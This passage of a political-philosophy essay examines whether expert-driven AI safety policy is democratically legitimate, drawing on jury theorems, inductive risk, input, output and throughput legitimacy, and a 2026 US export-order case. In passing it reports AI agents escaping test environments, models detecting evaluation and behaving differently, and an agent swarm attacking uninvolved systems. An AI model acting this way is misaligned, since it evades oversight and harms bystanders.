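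His argument avoids the third premise of the usual case for epistocracy, since it requires only that the incompetent should not be in charge. He concedes that an exam would violate Estlund's acceptability requirement, because reasonable people will disagree about where to set the pass mark. But he thinks universal suffrage is more unjust than an exam, and that restricting suffrage would probably lead to better policy. In *Against Democracy*, Brennan likewise judges democracy by its results and finds them inadequate.

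An exam on frontier AI would be a bad way to choose who decides AI policy. The people most likely to pass work for AI companies or belong to the safety movement, which critics point out draws heavily on young, educated white men. Estlund calls this the demographic objection. The people who pass may share biases that the exam can't detect, and these could outweigh the benefits of their greater knowledge. Brennan accepts that a reasonable person could worry about this, though he expects the restricted electorate to make better decisions anyway. Whoever wrote the exam could also use it to exclude particular groups, as Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

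The competence principle has some force even without the exam. If senators vote on an AI bill that none of them understands, the people it binds have a real complaint. But the senators could hire better staff, hold hearings or take longer over the bill without taking the vote away from anyone.

### Whether the many know better than the few

Brennan assumes that incompetent voters make an incompetent electorate. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a group can be far more accurate than its members. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty.

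Suppose five experts vote on whether a proposed safety test would catch a certain kind of dangerous model, and each independently has a 0.70 probability of answering correctly. A majority of them would be right about 84% of the time. A majority of 101 citizens would be right about as often, even if each had only a 0.55 probability of answering correctly. With 1,001 such citizens, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. These figures come from summing C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k) over every k greater than n/2, where n is the number of voters, p is each voter's probability of being right, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n.

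The same mathematics implies that majorities do badly when each voter is slightly less reliable than a coin flip. If each citizen is right with probability 0.45, a majority of 101 citizens is right only about 16% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure. This could easily happen on a technical question. For example, most people may wrongly conclude that a model is safe because it sounds careful and polite.

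Independence is an even bigger problem. Secret ballots stop people from copying each other's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never meet can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same misleading evidence. Suppose that public information about AI is good four times out of five, and each citizen is then right with probability 0.60. The rest of the time it misleads people, and the probability falls to 0.35. The average citizen is still right 55% of the time, but a majority of 101 citizens is right only about 78% of the time, and even a hundred million voters couldn't do better than 80%. If the information misled people half the time, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40, the average citizen would still be right 55% of the time, but the majority in a huge electorate would be right only half the time, less often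 than one person chosen at random.

The entry describes a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. Voters' errors may be independent once we hold fixed everything the voters have in common, including the evidence they saw. But in some of those situations the evidence is bad, and most voters will be wrong. The entry responds by assuming only that voters' competence is above one half by a given amount at least as often as it is below by the same amount. This weaker assumption doesn't imply that huge electorates are infallible, but it still supports the more believable claim that bigger groups tend to do better.

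Experts have correlated errors too. Five researchers who trained in the same few laboratories, take grants from the same foundation and rely on the same evaluation may be no more accurate together than one researcher who is right 70% of the time. AI safety is a small field, so this is a serious possibility. The theorem can't be used to show in general whether citizens or experts will be more accurate, because that depends on how correlated each group's errors are, which nobody has measured for AI. Estlund wants to defend democracy on partly epistemic grounds, but he thinks the obstacles to applying the theorem to it are fatal.

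Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, bases her defense of the many on cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem, sort it into categories and look for solutions. In the film *Twelve Angry Men*, one dissenting juror starts a discussion in which ordinary people, most of them initially wrong, correct each other until they reach the right verdict. Landemore thinks democracies do this on a larger scale, first by deliberating and then by voting. She also makes a stronger claim, which *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) quotes and attacks, that democratic procedures will probably beat any undemocratic one, including "a council of experts".

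She draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who summarised it as "diversity trumps ability". Romaniega (2023) gives a small example in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. Four possible solutions to a problem score 25, 50, 75 and 100. One problem solver, Ann, can improve the 25 to a 50 and the 75 to a 100, but gets stuck at 50. Bob can only improve a 50 to a 75. Ann does better on average, but a team of Anns starting at 25 gets stuck at 50, while Ann and Bob together reach 100.

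Romaniega objects that the theorem needs much more than diversity. Everyone must score the solutions the same way, there must be a single best one, nobody may make a solution worse, and someone must be able to improve on any solution except the best. The losing team must also consist of clones of the best problem solver. Real panels of experts contain different people, and Bob is useful because he can do something that Ann can't, which is a kind of ability. When Romaniega replaces the clones and some other assumptions with ones he considers more realistic, he gets a theorem on which ability beats diversity. Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* also calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". Several authors have replied to her, mostly about the computer simulations, but no simulation can justify the assumption that everyone scores solutions the same way, and people disagree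 about AI partly because they want different things.

Landemore concedes that if voters share a bias, majority rule will amplify it and can do worse than a randomly chosen citizen. She thinks this is unlikely in a free society with plenty of dissent. Her argument is less reassuring for AI than for schools or taxes, because AI is new to most people and much of what they hear about it comes from a few companies.

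A more modest version of her argument still holds. People with different experience notice different problems, so the Commons committee should have heard from a trade union too. This is a good reason to widen the discussion, but it doesn't show that a random group of citizens would judge a safety test better than a varied group of specialists.

### Which experts, and how far they disagree

Several groups count as experts on AI. The engineer who trains a model, the security researcher who tries to break it, the economist who studies layoffs and the biologist who knows how hard it is to grow a virus all know things the others don't. Viehoff defines an expert as someone who judges a particular issue more reliably than a particular other person does. By that standard, the engineer is a layman on most AI policy issues. Many who know frontier models best also work for the companies that sell them,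 so they could gain or lose money depending on the rules.

Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for human-level AI was 2047, and notes that leaders of the major AI companies expect superintelligence within years. A government can spend much longer on consultation if it believes the researchers than if it believes the company leaders.

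In other survey results that Rost cites, AI researchers' median date also varied with the wording of the question, from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s. Anyone who quotes "the expert view" on timelines has therefore chosen whom to ask and how.

The company leaders may well be right, since they can see new models before the public does. But people who expect AI to be extremely important are more likely to start or join an AI company and to stay there. Their confidence may therefore come as much from what they believed when they arrived as from what they have learned since.

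It would help to check experts' past forecasts about the next year or two, and people who keep getting these right deserve more attention. Some warnings about control can also be tested on a small scale. Narayan's report to Parliament on agents that escaped their limits is evidence that at least one kind of predicted failure happens. But the forecasts that matter most for policy are the hardest to check. Nobody can build up a record of correctly predicting human extinction. If strict rules prevent a disaster, the world afterwards may look the same as if there had never been any danger, so the people who called for the rules can't easily prove they were right.

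This is Viehoff's convergence problem again, in an area where he thought it would be milder. He concedes that even scientific experts are hard to identify when someone works hard enough to discredit them, as opponents of climate policy have done. An official who promises to follow the experts on AI still has to choose which ones. But officials shouldn't wait for the experts to agree before taking them into account. If some serious people expect a transformation within a few years and others not until the 2040s, officials have reason to prepare for the early date as well as the late one.

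### Technical questions and value questions

Experts who agreed about every fact could still disagree about policy. Estimating how likely a model is to help a beginner make a dangerous virus is a technical problem, but deciding how much of that risk people should accept in return for faster medical research depends on values, and a degree in computer science doesn't help much with that. Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" is a value judgment, and so is a safety researcher's claim that no commercial benefit could justify a 1% chance of catastrophe. Either might be correct, but knowing how the models work isn't enough to show that it is.

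Questions of fact and questions of value are hard to keep apart. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that doing science requires value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

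A small calculation shows how it works for AI. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p, releasing a dangerous model would do harm M, and holding back a safe one would do harm F. Holding the model back is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or p is greater than F / (F + M). If the harm from release is nine times as bad as the needless delay, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Two scientists who both put the probability of danger at 5% can therefore give opposite answers when a minister asks whether the model is safe enough to release, if they weigh the two harms differently, and the minister may think they disagree about the science.

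Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report a probability, such as 5%, and let someone else decide what to do about it. Safety institutes should follow this advice more often, but Rudner had already pointed out that settling on 5% means accepting that the evidence for 5% is good enough. Heather Douglas later showed that values enter even earlier, for instance when pathologists decide whether an ambiguous slide of a rat's liver shows a tumour. AI testers face similar choices. They must decide whether alarming behaviour that appears once in a thousand runs is a finding or a glitch, and how long to look for such behaviour before reporting that a model can't produce it.

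Facts do not depend on anyone's preferences, and a tester who dislikes a company should not inflate its risk estimate. But because of inductive risk, a verdict of "safe" that is presented as purely technical usually depends on someone's view of how to weigh the risk of approving a dangerous system against the risk of rejecting a safe one. The public may never have heard of that view, let alone agreed to it.

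### Citizens choose the ends and experts the means

Many democratic theorists respond by dividing the labour between citizens and experts. In Thomas Christiano's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citizens should choose their society's aims and leave experts to work out how to achieve them. People think about what they value every day, but they can't all learn enough social science to compare policies without neglecting their own jobs. For AI, citizens would decide what benefits they want and how much risk they will accept, while experts would advise on which tests, limits and penalties would keep the risk that low. Citizens would remain in charge without all having to understand machine learning.

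Delegating to experts works tolerably well for some institutions. A legislature can tell a central bank to keep inflation near 2% and leave the interest rates to economists. If inflation reaches 9%, everyone can see it, and the legislature can change the bank's leadership or its instructions. Rost argues that delegation to expert bodies depends on this ability to monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. He worries about a future in which superintelligent AI systems govern people who can't assess them at all. The gap between human experts and citizens is much smaller, but the same abilities are already weak in AI policy.

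One difficulty is that AI policy has no measurable target like the inflation rate. A law might instruct an agency to keep the chance of catastrophe below one in a million per year, but no instrument measures that chance, and the experts who estimate it would also report whether they had met the target. The encyclopedia entry calls the general version of this a huge principal-agent problem, in which those who delegate a task can't easily tell whether the people doing it are pursuing their assigned aims or their own. The problem is worse when the experts depend on AI companies or a few donors for their jobs.

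Citizens also need experts' help to choose their ends. Hardly anyone has a settled opinion about how much risk from frontier AI is worth a cure for some disease, and to form one they would have to know roughly what is possible and when. Someone who hears that powerful AI is 25 years away may sensibly want different things from someone who hears that it is two years away, so the experts who supply the forecasts influence the ends as well as the means. Landemore has since proposed an assembly of randomly chosen citizens on AI, which would still need somebody to brief it.

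Legislatures can fix some of this. They can set the threshold themselves, in numbers where possible, and require testers to publish their probability estimates, how hard they looked for problems, and which kind of error they tried hardest to avoid. They can also fund a second team from a different source to check the first team's work. This would make it easier for officials to see when experts are really disagreeing about how much risk to accept, and to decide that part themselves.

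## Judging AI policy by participation, procedure and results

Even if a legislature sets its own risk threshold and has the experts' work checked, someone who dislikes the resulting law can still ask what gives anyone the right to impose it. A defender could point to the election that chose the legislators, the care they took over the law, or the disasters it prevents. Political scientists worked out the differences between these answers largely in debates about the European Union, where elections do less than usual to justify government decisions.

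### Input and output

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, asks why anyone should obey a collective decision they disagree with, and takes two answers from Abraham Lincoln. Government *by* the people has input legitimacy because decisions come from citizens' own preferences, so obeying them is a kind of self-rule. Government *for* the people has output legitimacy because decisions serve the common interest by solving problems that people can't solve alone, through markets, or by cooperating voluntarily. A law requiring safety tests for frontier models has input legitimacy if voters wanted it and their representatives passed it. It has output legitimacy if the tests protect people from harms that neither the companies nor their customers would have prevented.

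Scharpf's idea of output legitimacy includes good results, but also individual rights, independent courts and elections that let voters punish officials, because these stop officials from using their power for themselves or their friends. An AI safety agency that prevented every disaster would therefore still fall short on output if nobody could sue, question or replace it.

Scharpf worried about the European Union because majority rule depends on a shared identity. People can accept being outvoted if they think of the majority as their own people and trust it to care about their welfare. He borrowed an example from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who imagined Germany absorbing Denmark and offering the Danes full representation in the German parliament. Even then, the Danes wouldn't feel that they governed themselves. Scharpf saw no European identity strong enough to let a European majority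 impose large sacrifices on a minority, so the EU had to rely on good results and on agreement between national governments.

Such agreements can benefit every country without matching what most of their citizens asked for. To adapt Scharpf's example to AI, suppose that three countries are negotiating how many months of testing to require for a frontier model. None is required now. Voters in country A want one month, those in B three and those in C five. If each negotiator has to deliver exactly what voters at home want, there will be no agreement. A three-month rule comes closest to what the countries want overall, missing their wishes by a total of four months, compared with six for a one-month rule. But A would rather have no rule than a three-month one, so B and C have to compensate it. If each gives A something worth one month, A does as well as it would under a one-month rule, and B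 and C do better than they would under that rule.

Everyone gains, but voters in A and C end up with a rule they didn't ask for. Their governments can't fully explain why, because the bargaining depends on confidential talks and guesses about what the other side would accept. Parliaments can only accept or reject the result. Burnham's proposed global agreement on AI would have the same problem. Scharpf warns that governments in this position start to sound paternalistic and technocratic, insisting that they are doing their best in a dangerous world and that more public involvement would only make the job harder.

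### Throughput, and what can make up for what

The political scientist Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a third category, throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between the public's demands and the government's decisions. It depends on whether the process is competent, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. These qualities can conflict. An agency that consults every interested group may take too long to do its job, and negotiators may be less frank on camera.

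Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that input and output can partly make up for each other. Good policy may offset weak participation, and people may stand by an ineffective policy because they chose it. A good process can't make up for a lack of participation or results, but a bad process can discredit both. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and improper contracts. The scandal overshadowed the Commission's achievements, including its work on enlarging the EU, and helped critics who already called the EU undemocratic.

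It's less clear that Scharpf thinks input and output can replace each other. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, cite him for that view, but Schmidt reports in an earlier article that he considers both necessary. The second reading better fits his 1998 paper, where he writes that output standards complement majority rule everywhere. Letting output replace input also commits what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, because governing well doesn't by itself give anyone a right to govern.

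A more defensible arrangement relies on democratic approval first and results later. Scharpf points out that national governments and parliaments openly debated and approved the European Central Bank's independence before it began setting interest rates. After that, the bank had to justify itself mostly by results. A legislature could set up an AI safety agency in the same way. But such a body has little else to justify its authority when the results are bad. Scharpf later described the euro crisis, in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity*, as a failure of the monetary union's output legitimacy.

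Schmidt's claims are partly about perceived legitimacy. She argues, for instance, that theorists would struggle to persuade the public that a good process offsets bad results. Experiments can test such claims. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues used vignette and field experiments to compare the effects of a fair procedure and of getting the decision one wanted. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept decisions, but getting their way mattered much more.

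That finding doesn't show that people care mainly about output legitimacy, because a decision can suit someone without solving any common problem. Similarly, an engineer who loses a job because of a safety rule may reject the rule however many lives it saves. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, cites experimental evidence that inclusive consultation can make regulation seem more legitimate, but doesn't report how large the effect was. If the effect is small, consultation won't reconcile many people to an AI law they hate. It might still be worth doing, because people can be owed a hearing even if it doesn't change how they feel.

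### Being able to tell

People may be unable to find out whether a policy meets a given standard of participation, procedure or results. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that this inability alone can make government illegitimate. Lazar mainly discusses opaque computer systems, such as software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but the argument applies to anyone who governs others when the stakes are high.

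Lazar asks three things about power: what it is for, how people use it and who has the right to use it. Good ends answer only the first. A good enough end can sometimes justify power that fails on the other two, but only if there is no less objectionable way to achieve it, and even then something wrong remains. The publicity condition is that a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to determine that the powerful are governing in the right way and have the right to govern. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

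1. Power is legitimate only if people can hold those who use it to account, and only if the community has authorised them.
2. People can't hold anyone to account for breaking rules if they can't tell whether anyone has broken them.
3. Authorising someone is like giving consent, which is doubtful when people don't know what they are agreeing to and can't tell whether it is still in force.
4. So power that people can't check is not fully legitimate, even if those who hold it happen to be using it well.

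To illustrate the third premise, Lazar imagines a town that wants 100 new litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders someone to pick up litter. The town did choose the constable, but nobody can confirm it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority.

Nobody in Lazar's town could ever vouch for anyone, so an impostor would do just as well as a real constable. This makes the constable different from a police officer who has lost a badge, who has authority and merely can't prove it, because the officer's colleagues could vouch for the badge.

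Officials meet this condition if they could explain how their system of deciding works, even if they don't explain every decision and citizens don't follow every calculation. A safety institute could keep dangerous test questions secret and still publish who sets its thresholds, what happens when a model crosses one and how a company can appeal. The institute would find the condition much harder to meet if it based its claim to legitimacy on having prevented a catastrophe.

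### The output defence of expert-driven safety policy

Some people who favour strong AI safety rules would say that a mandate hardly matters when the stakes are this high. Their argument is about output:

1. A catastrophe caused by AI would harm nearly everyone, whatever else they want from life.
2. So preventing one serves the common interest.
3. Policies that experts design make a catastrophe much less likely.
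4. A policy that serves the common interest this well is legitimate, even if the public never asked for it.

The first premise is unusually strong for an argument of this kind. Most policies have winners and losers, so saying that one serves "the common interest" often hides a dispute about whose interest, but hardly anyone would benefit if an AI system caused a pandemic. People who agree on preventing one can still disagree about how much to give up for it, and the burdens of safety rules won't fall equally on everyone. The fourth premise repeats the expert/boss fallacy.

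The third premise has a different problem. Even a very successful policy would leave little evidence of its success. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% each year without a policy and 0.5% with it. If the years are independent, the chance of 20 catastrophe-free years is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, without the policy and 0.995^20, or about 0.90, with it. That outcome is only about 1.1 times as likely if the policy works as if it does nothing. Someone who initially thought the policy was equally likely to work or do nothing should then be about 52.5% confident that it works.

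The ratio of those two probabilities is called a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 20 would be fairly persuasive. Each quiet year multiplies it by 0.995/0.99, so reaching 20 takes ln(20) / ln(0.995/0.99) years, or roughly 595.

| Annual risk without the policy | Annual risk with it | Likelihood ratio after 20 quiet years | Quiet years needed for a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.1 | about 595 |
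| 1% | 0% | 1.2 | about 298 |
| 10% | 5% | 2.9 | about 55 |

Even for a perfect policy, it would take about three centuries to show this way that it works. If the risk is 10% a year, as some of the more worried people think, the evidence builds up faster, but without the policy there would be only a 12% chance of getting through the 20 years. These figures also assume a constant annual risk, but the risk will change if AI keeps changing.

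Halving a 1% annual risk of catastrophe would be an enormous achievement, and it would be a mistake to reject the policy just because nobody could prove it had worked. But its defenders can't expect other people to accept "we prevented it" as a reason to let them go on deciding. The companies and politicians who oppose regulation can't claim that a decade without a catastrophe proves them right either. With a 1% annual risk, there is about a 90% chance of such a decade even if the regulation they blocked would have halved that risk.

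### What could stand in for results

Regulators are more likely to learn from events that happen often. Suppose that companies would normally have 20 near misses a year, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test environment before anyone stops it, and that a good policy would cut this to 10. Assuming that near misses happen independently at a steady rate, a first-year count of 10 is about 21 times as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't. That year would provide as much evidence about the policy's effect on near misses as 595 years without a catastrophe would provide about its effect on catastrophes.

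A fall in reported near misses may not mean that a policy has made AI safer. The policy might stop clumsy agents from escaping but do nothing about more capable ones that hide what they are doing. The count also depends on how much companies report. It could rise under a good rule that makes them report more, even as the danger falls, and drop under a bad rule that discourages reporting. To show that a policy reduces near misses, officials would need a fixed definition, a duty to report and some idea of how much testing the companies were doing.

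Medicine has a system for overseeing AI that partly works. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six ways of governing AI, and the Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices do best on accountability. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. The ratings are one person's judgement, as Rost admits, but the agency does collect reports of harm in a public database and can order recalls, so outsiders can see at least some of what goes wrong and what the agency does about it. The database and recalls work because faulty devices harm patients one at a time, and a doctor can notice and report the harm.

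Audits can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, secured its model and acted on what it found. This is useful even if nobody knows the annual risk of catastrophe. But audits that rely on a model's behaviour have a weakness that audits of medical scanners don't, because recent models can, as Rost notes, detect when someone is evaluating them and behave differently. Openness about test results doesn't help much if the results are misleading.

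Comparing countries is even less promising for the worst risks. If one state bans AI companions for children and a neighbouring state doesn't, researchers can compare what happens to the children, but a catastrophe wouldn't stay in the country whose rules failed. A few companies in a few countries also sell the same frontier models almost everywhere, so there may be no unaffected country to use as a comparison. Comparing companies is difficult too, because those that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, may already have been careful.

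These substitutes could help outsiders check output arguments, but most of them need a good process first. Someone has to define a near miss, collect the reports and publish even the embarrassing ones. Schmidt and Wood say that throughput matters most when a policy's results are unclear in the short term, as they are in AI safety.

### The argument from urgency

Another defence of deciding without the public is that there isn't time to consult it. In Ter-Minassian's version of this argument, AI develops faster than democracies decide and some high-stakes decisions need an immediate expert response, so expert-led governance may suit immediate problems better. Ter-Minassian cites the COVID-19 lockdowns as a precedent, saying that epidemiologists' knowledge necessarily took priority over public opinion.

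Epidemiologists advised on pandemic lockdowns, but governments generally ordered them, and voters could later remove those governments. This precedent shows that elected officials sometimes have to act quickly on expert advice, but it doesn't show that experts should decide for them.

Emergency declarations also tend to outlast their causes. For example, Congress let the law behind American export controls lapse in 2001 and didn't pass a permanent replacement until 2018. Presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. Renewing the emergency was easier than passing a law, though few people thought the same sudden crisis had lasted 17 years.

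The people who declare emergencies are often the ones who gain power from them. A safety expert who says there is no time for hearings will probably gain influence if people believe it. So will a company executive who says there is no time to regulate because China is catching up, or a president who says national security can't wait for Congress. Any of them may be sincere, and even right, but the public has good reason to want a second opinion.

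The best reply is that delaying a restriction is also a decision. If a citizens' panel needs six months to consider a dangerous model and the company plans to release it next week, the company will decide the matter unless the release is paused while the panel meets. People who benefit from the lack of a rule didn't need anyone's permission to do so. Requiring full participation before any restriction, but not before any release, therefore favors those who want to release.

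How much a delay adds to the risk depends on when the danger comes. Suppose a six-month consultation delays the policy that halves a 1% annual risk. The delay adds about 0.25 percentage points to the total risk. If the consultation improves the policy so that it cuts the risk by two thirds instead of half, the better policy makes up for that added risk about a year and a half after it starts. In that case urgency is a weak reason to skip the consultation. But if most of the danger lies in a particular release next week, the consultation comes too late, and it makes sense to stop the release first and consult afterwards.

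Urgency can justify a short pause better than a lasting transfer of power. Lazar's requirement that there be no less objectionable way to achieve the same end supports this conclusion. A minister might need to stop a release overnight, but rarely needs to keep the reasons secret for months. An emergency order can also expire unless the legislature votes to extend it, which allows time for consultation before the vote.

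### Pre-release access and the order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the United States government used both a new system for examining AI models before release and an emergency order against a company. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation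 and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. It couldn't easily have done so because, as Just Security explained, a binding licensing scheme would have to be based on an existing law or a new one from Congress.

Ten days later the government told Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The company shut the models off for all customers to make sure it complied. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an American official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations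 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) had to rely on Anthropic's description of it as citing "national security authorities".

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It added that it didn't think this should become the long-term default (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic. The company had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, Fortune, 2026).

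The system does fairly well on input. Voters elected the president, who can dismiss the officials who run it, and Congress had passed a law on export controls. The government therefore has a much better claim to decide than any foundation or AI company. But the president had no obvious mandate for this policy. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* points out that the administration came in promising to get government out of the industry's way, then began intervening company by company without clear rules. Congress had also never voted on whether the government should approve AI models before release.

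Its procedure is much worse. On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was final, but it did not release the document, the tests' metrics or a starting date (Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials met leading technology companies the next day. The public learned from reporters that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on companies voluntarily giving it access.

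It is reasonable to keep the NSA's hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to do well or badly on published tests and criminals might learn from them, but that doesn't justify hiding the framework itself. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company that thinks officials have misclassified its model can't use the order to challenge them. Anthropic had already quarrelled with the administration over military uses of its models, and without published reasons outsiders can't tell whether the June order was a security decision, a punishment or both.

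Critics with very different politics agree that the system isn't really voluntary. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it "voluntary" in name only, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary preapproval regime. They seem to be right about how it worked in June, because a company that has just watched the government shut down a rival's best product will think hard before declining a voluntary review. The James Madison Institute adds that a government able to block a company's revenue can also demand other things, including limits on what a model may say.

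This is a clear case of bad throughput damaging input. Voters can punish a president for licensing AI too strictly or too loosely, but that is harder when the government denies that it licenses AI and won't publish the rules. The system also fails Lazar's publicity condition, since a reasonably competent citizen can confirm who signed the order but can't find out how officials apply it. AI safety advocates who like the outcome should still be worried, because officials could use the same unpublished rules to approve a model that ought to be stopped.

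The results are the hardest part to judge. The freeze on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, any 18-day period will pass without one about 99.95% of the time, whatever the government does, so the lack of a catastrophe is almost no evidence of whether the freeze helped. The harms were easier to see, because customers around the world lost a product they were using. The review may also do less than it seems to. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short to find problems.

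The government could still collect useful evidence. The executive order also set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Officials could report how many serious flaws each early review uncovered, how many were fixed before release and how often a review changed a company's plans. Outsiders could then begin to judge whether 30 days of access was achieving anything.

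## Unelected AI companies as the point of comparison

In June 2026 a single government order was enough to make Anthropic switch off its best models. Such orders are rare. Most of the time the companies decide for themselves what to build and when to release it, and nobody elected them. Safety advocates often point this out when critics ask who elected the advocates. Spelled out, their reply has four steps:

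1. Someone will decide how fast frontier AI advances and what precautions its makers take.
2. If safety advocates stay silent, it will mostly be company executives.
3. The public never gave those executives a mandate.
4. So the lack of a mandate is no special objection to the advocates.

If experts and activists stayed silent, AI executives would be largely unopposed. Unions, parents and people who live near data centers also put pressure on politicians, but few of those groups employ anyone who can read a safety evaluation.

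On a modest reading, the reply is that critics are inconsistent. Someone who thinks a dozen Horizon fellows endanger democracy but isn't bothered by company lobbyists is applying a rule to only one side. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the fellows' influence is legitimate. It also doesn't apply to people who object to influence from either side. Austin objects to executives and officials making high-stakes decisions in private, and could easily object to a foundation paying for Senate staff for the same reason.

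Some advocates go further and argue that their influence makes the whole system more legitimate. An official who hears only from the companies will probably end up serving them, while one who also hears from the companies' best-informed opponents knows more and can more easily say no to either side, so the decision is more the official's own.

This is partly right, but any legitimacy here comes from the official's authority, which the advocates only help the official use well. Rival powers don't create authority by competing. Suppose two gangs collect protection money on the same street. The shopkeepers may pay less than they would to a single gang, because each gang is afraid of driving them to the other. Even so, the gangs have no right to the money, either separately or together.

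A balance between lobbies can also be far from what the public wants. If the companies want no compulsory testing, the advocates want twelve months of it, and an official splits the difference, the result is six months whether the public wanted one month or eleven. And the lobbies check each other only where they disagree. If both assume that superintelligence is worth building as long as careful people build it, an official who listens to both will hear no argument against building it.

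### Liberty, property and the customer's choice

The companies can deny that they are in the same position as the advocates at all. Their case is a familiar one about private business:

1. People may make and sell things within the law without asking the public first.
2. Customers choose to use AI models and can stop.
3. If voters dislike what the companies do, elected governments can regulate it.
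4. So the companies are using their liberty and property, not ruling anyone, and they need no mandate.

The public doesn't vote on a bakery's recipes, and hardly anyone thinks it should. If AI companies are like bakeries, they have a stronger claim to legitimacy than the advocates do, because a baker makes decisions about their own bread, while a campaigner for a bread law wants the state to force every baker to comply.

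However, this defence covers only what companies do with their own products. When they lobby over AI laws, they try to shape rules for other people, just as the advocates do. The law also limits how owners may use their property, as speed limits do for car owners.

The appeal to customers' choice is weakest where AI affects people who never chose it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. One victim was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of the people harmed would not be OpenAI's customers.

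Societies usually deal with harm to bystanders through liability. A factory can open without an election, but it has to pay if it poisons the river. That works when the company can afford the damages and the victims are alive to sue, and neither is certain with AI companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who read this can put their money elsewhere, but people who don't invest face the same risk and can't decline it.

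Abiri goes further and argues that model makers already govern. AI systems rank speech and filter job applicants, and a few companies' rulebooks determine what people worldwide can get a model to discuss. Abiri calls this "de facto public authority without the ordinary pathways of public authorization". That is too strong if authority means a right to make decisions that others have a duty to respect. Nobody has a duty to obey a chatbot, and someone who dislikes one model's rules can use another, just as a reader can switch newspapers.

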